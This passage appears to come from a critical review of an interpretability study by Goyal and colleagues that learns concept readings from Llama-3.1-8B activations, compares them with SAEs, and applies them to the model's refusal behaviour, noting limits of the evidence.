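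To test the method, the researchers used real biographies but simulated the answers, so that they knew the true concepts. They scored how well each learned reading kept to a single concept, where 1 is perfect. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, readings trained only to predict the behaviour scored 0.05, although they contained most of the relevant information. Adding the second assumption raised the score to 0.86. SAEs scored at most 0.76, even though the researchers used labels to choose the most predictive latent for each concept. When they instead chose the two latents that best predicted the behaviour, the best score was 0.49.

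The comparison favours the new method because nobody had trained the SAEs to predict this behaviour, as Goyal and colleagues partly acknowledge. The simulated answers also satisfied the second assumption by design. Since the answers didn't come from Llama, the experiment shows that the method can separate occupation and gender in Llama's activations, but not that Llama uses them separately.

In a case study of Llama's real behaviour, Goyal and colleagues sorted prompts into three classes by how likely the model was to refuse them, and learned two readings. Harmful prompts, harmless prompts and harmless prompts that sounded harmful formed separate groups, and the differences between the groups lined up with the two readings, which the researchers interpret as harmfulness and topic. But they fixed the number of readings at two in advance, and nobody knows the true concepts behind the refusals.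 They also left steering to future work, so the readings may predict refusals without causing them.
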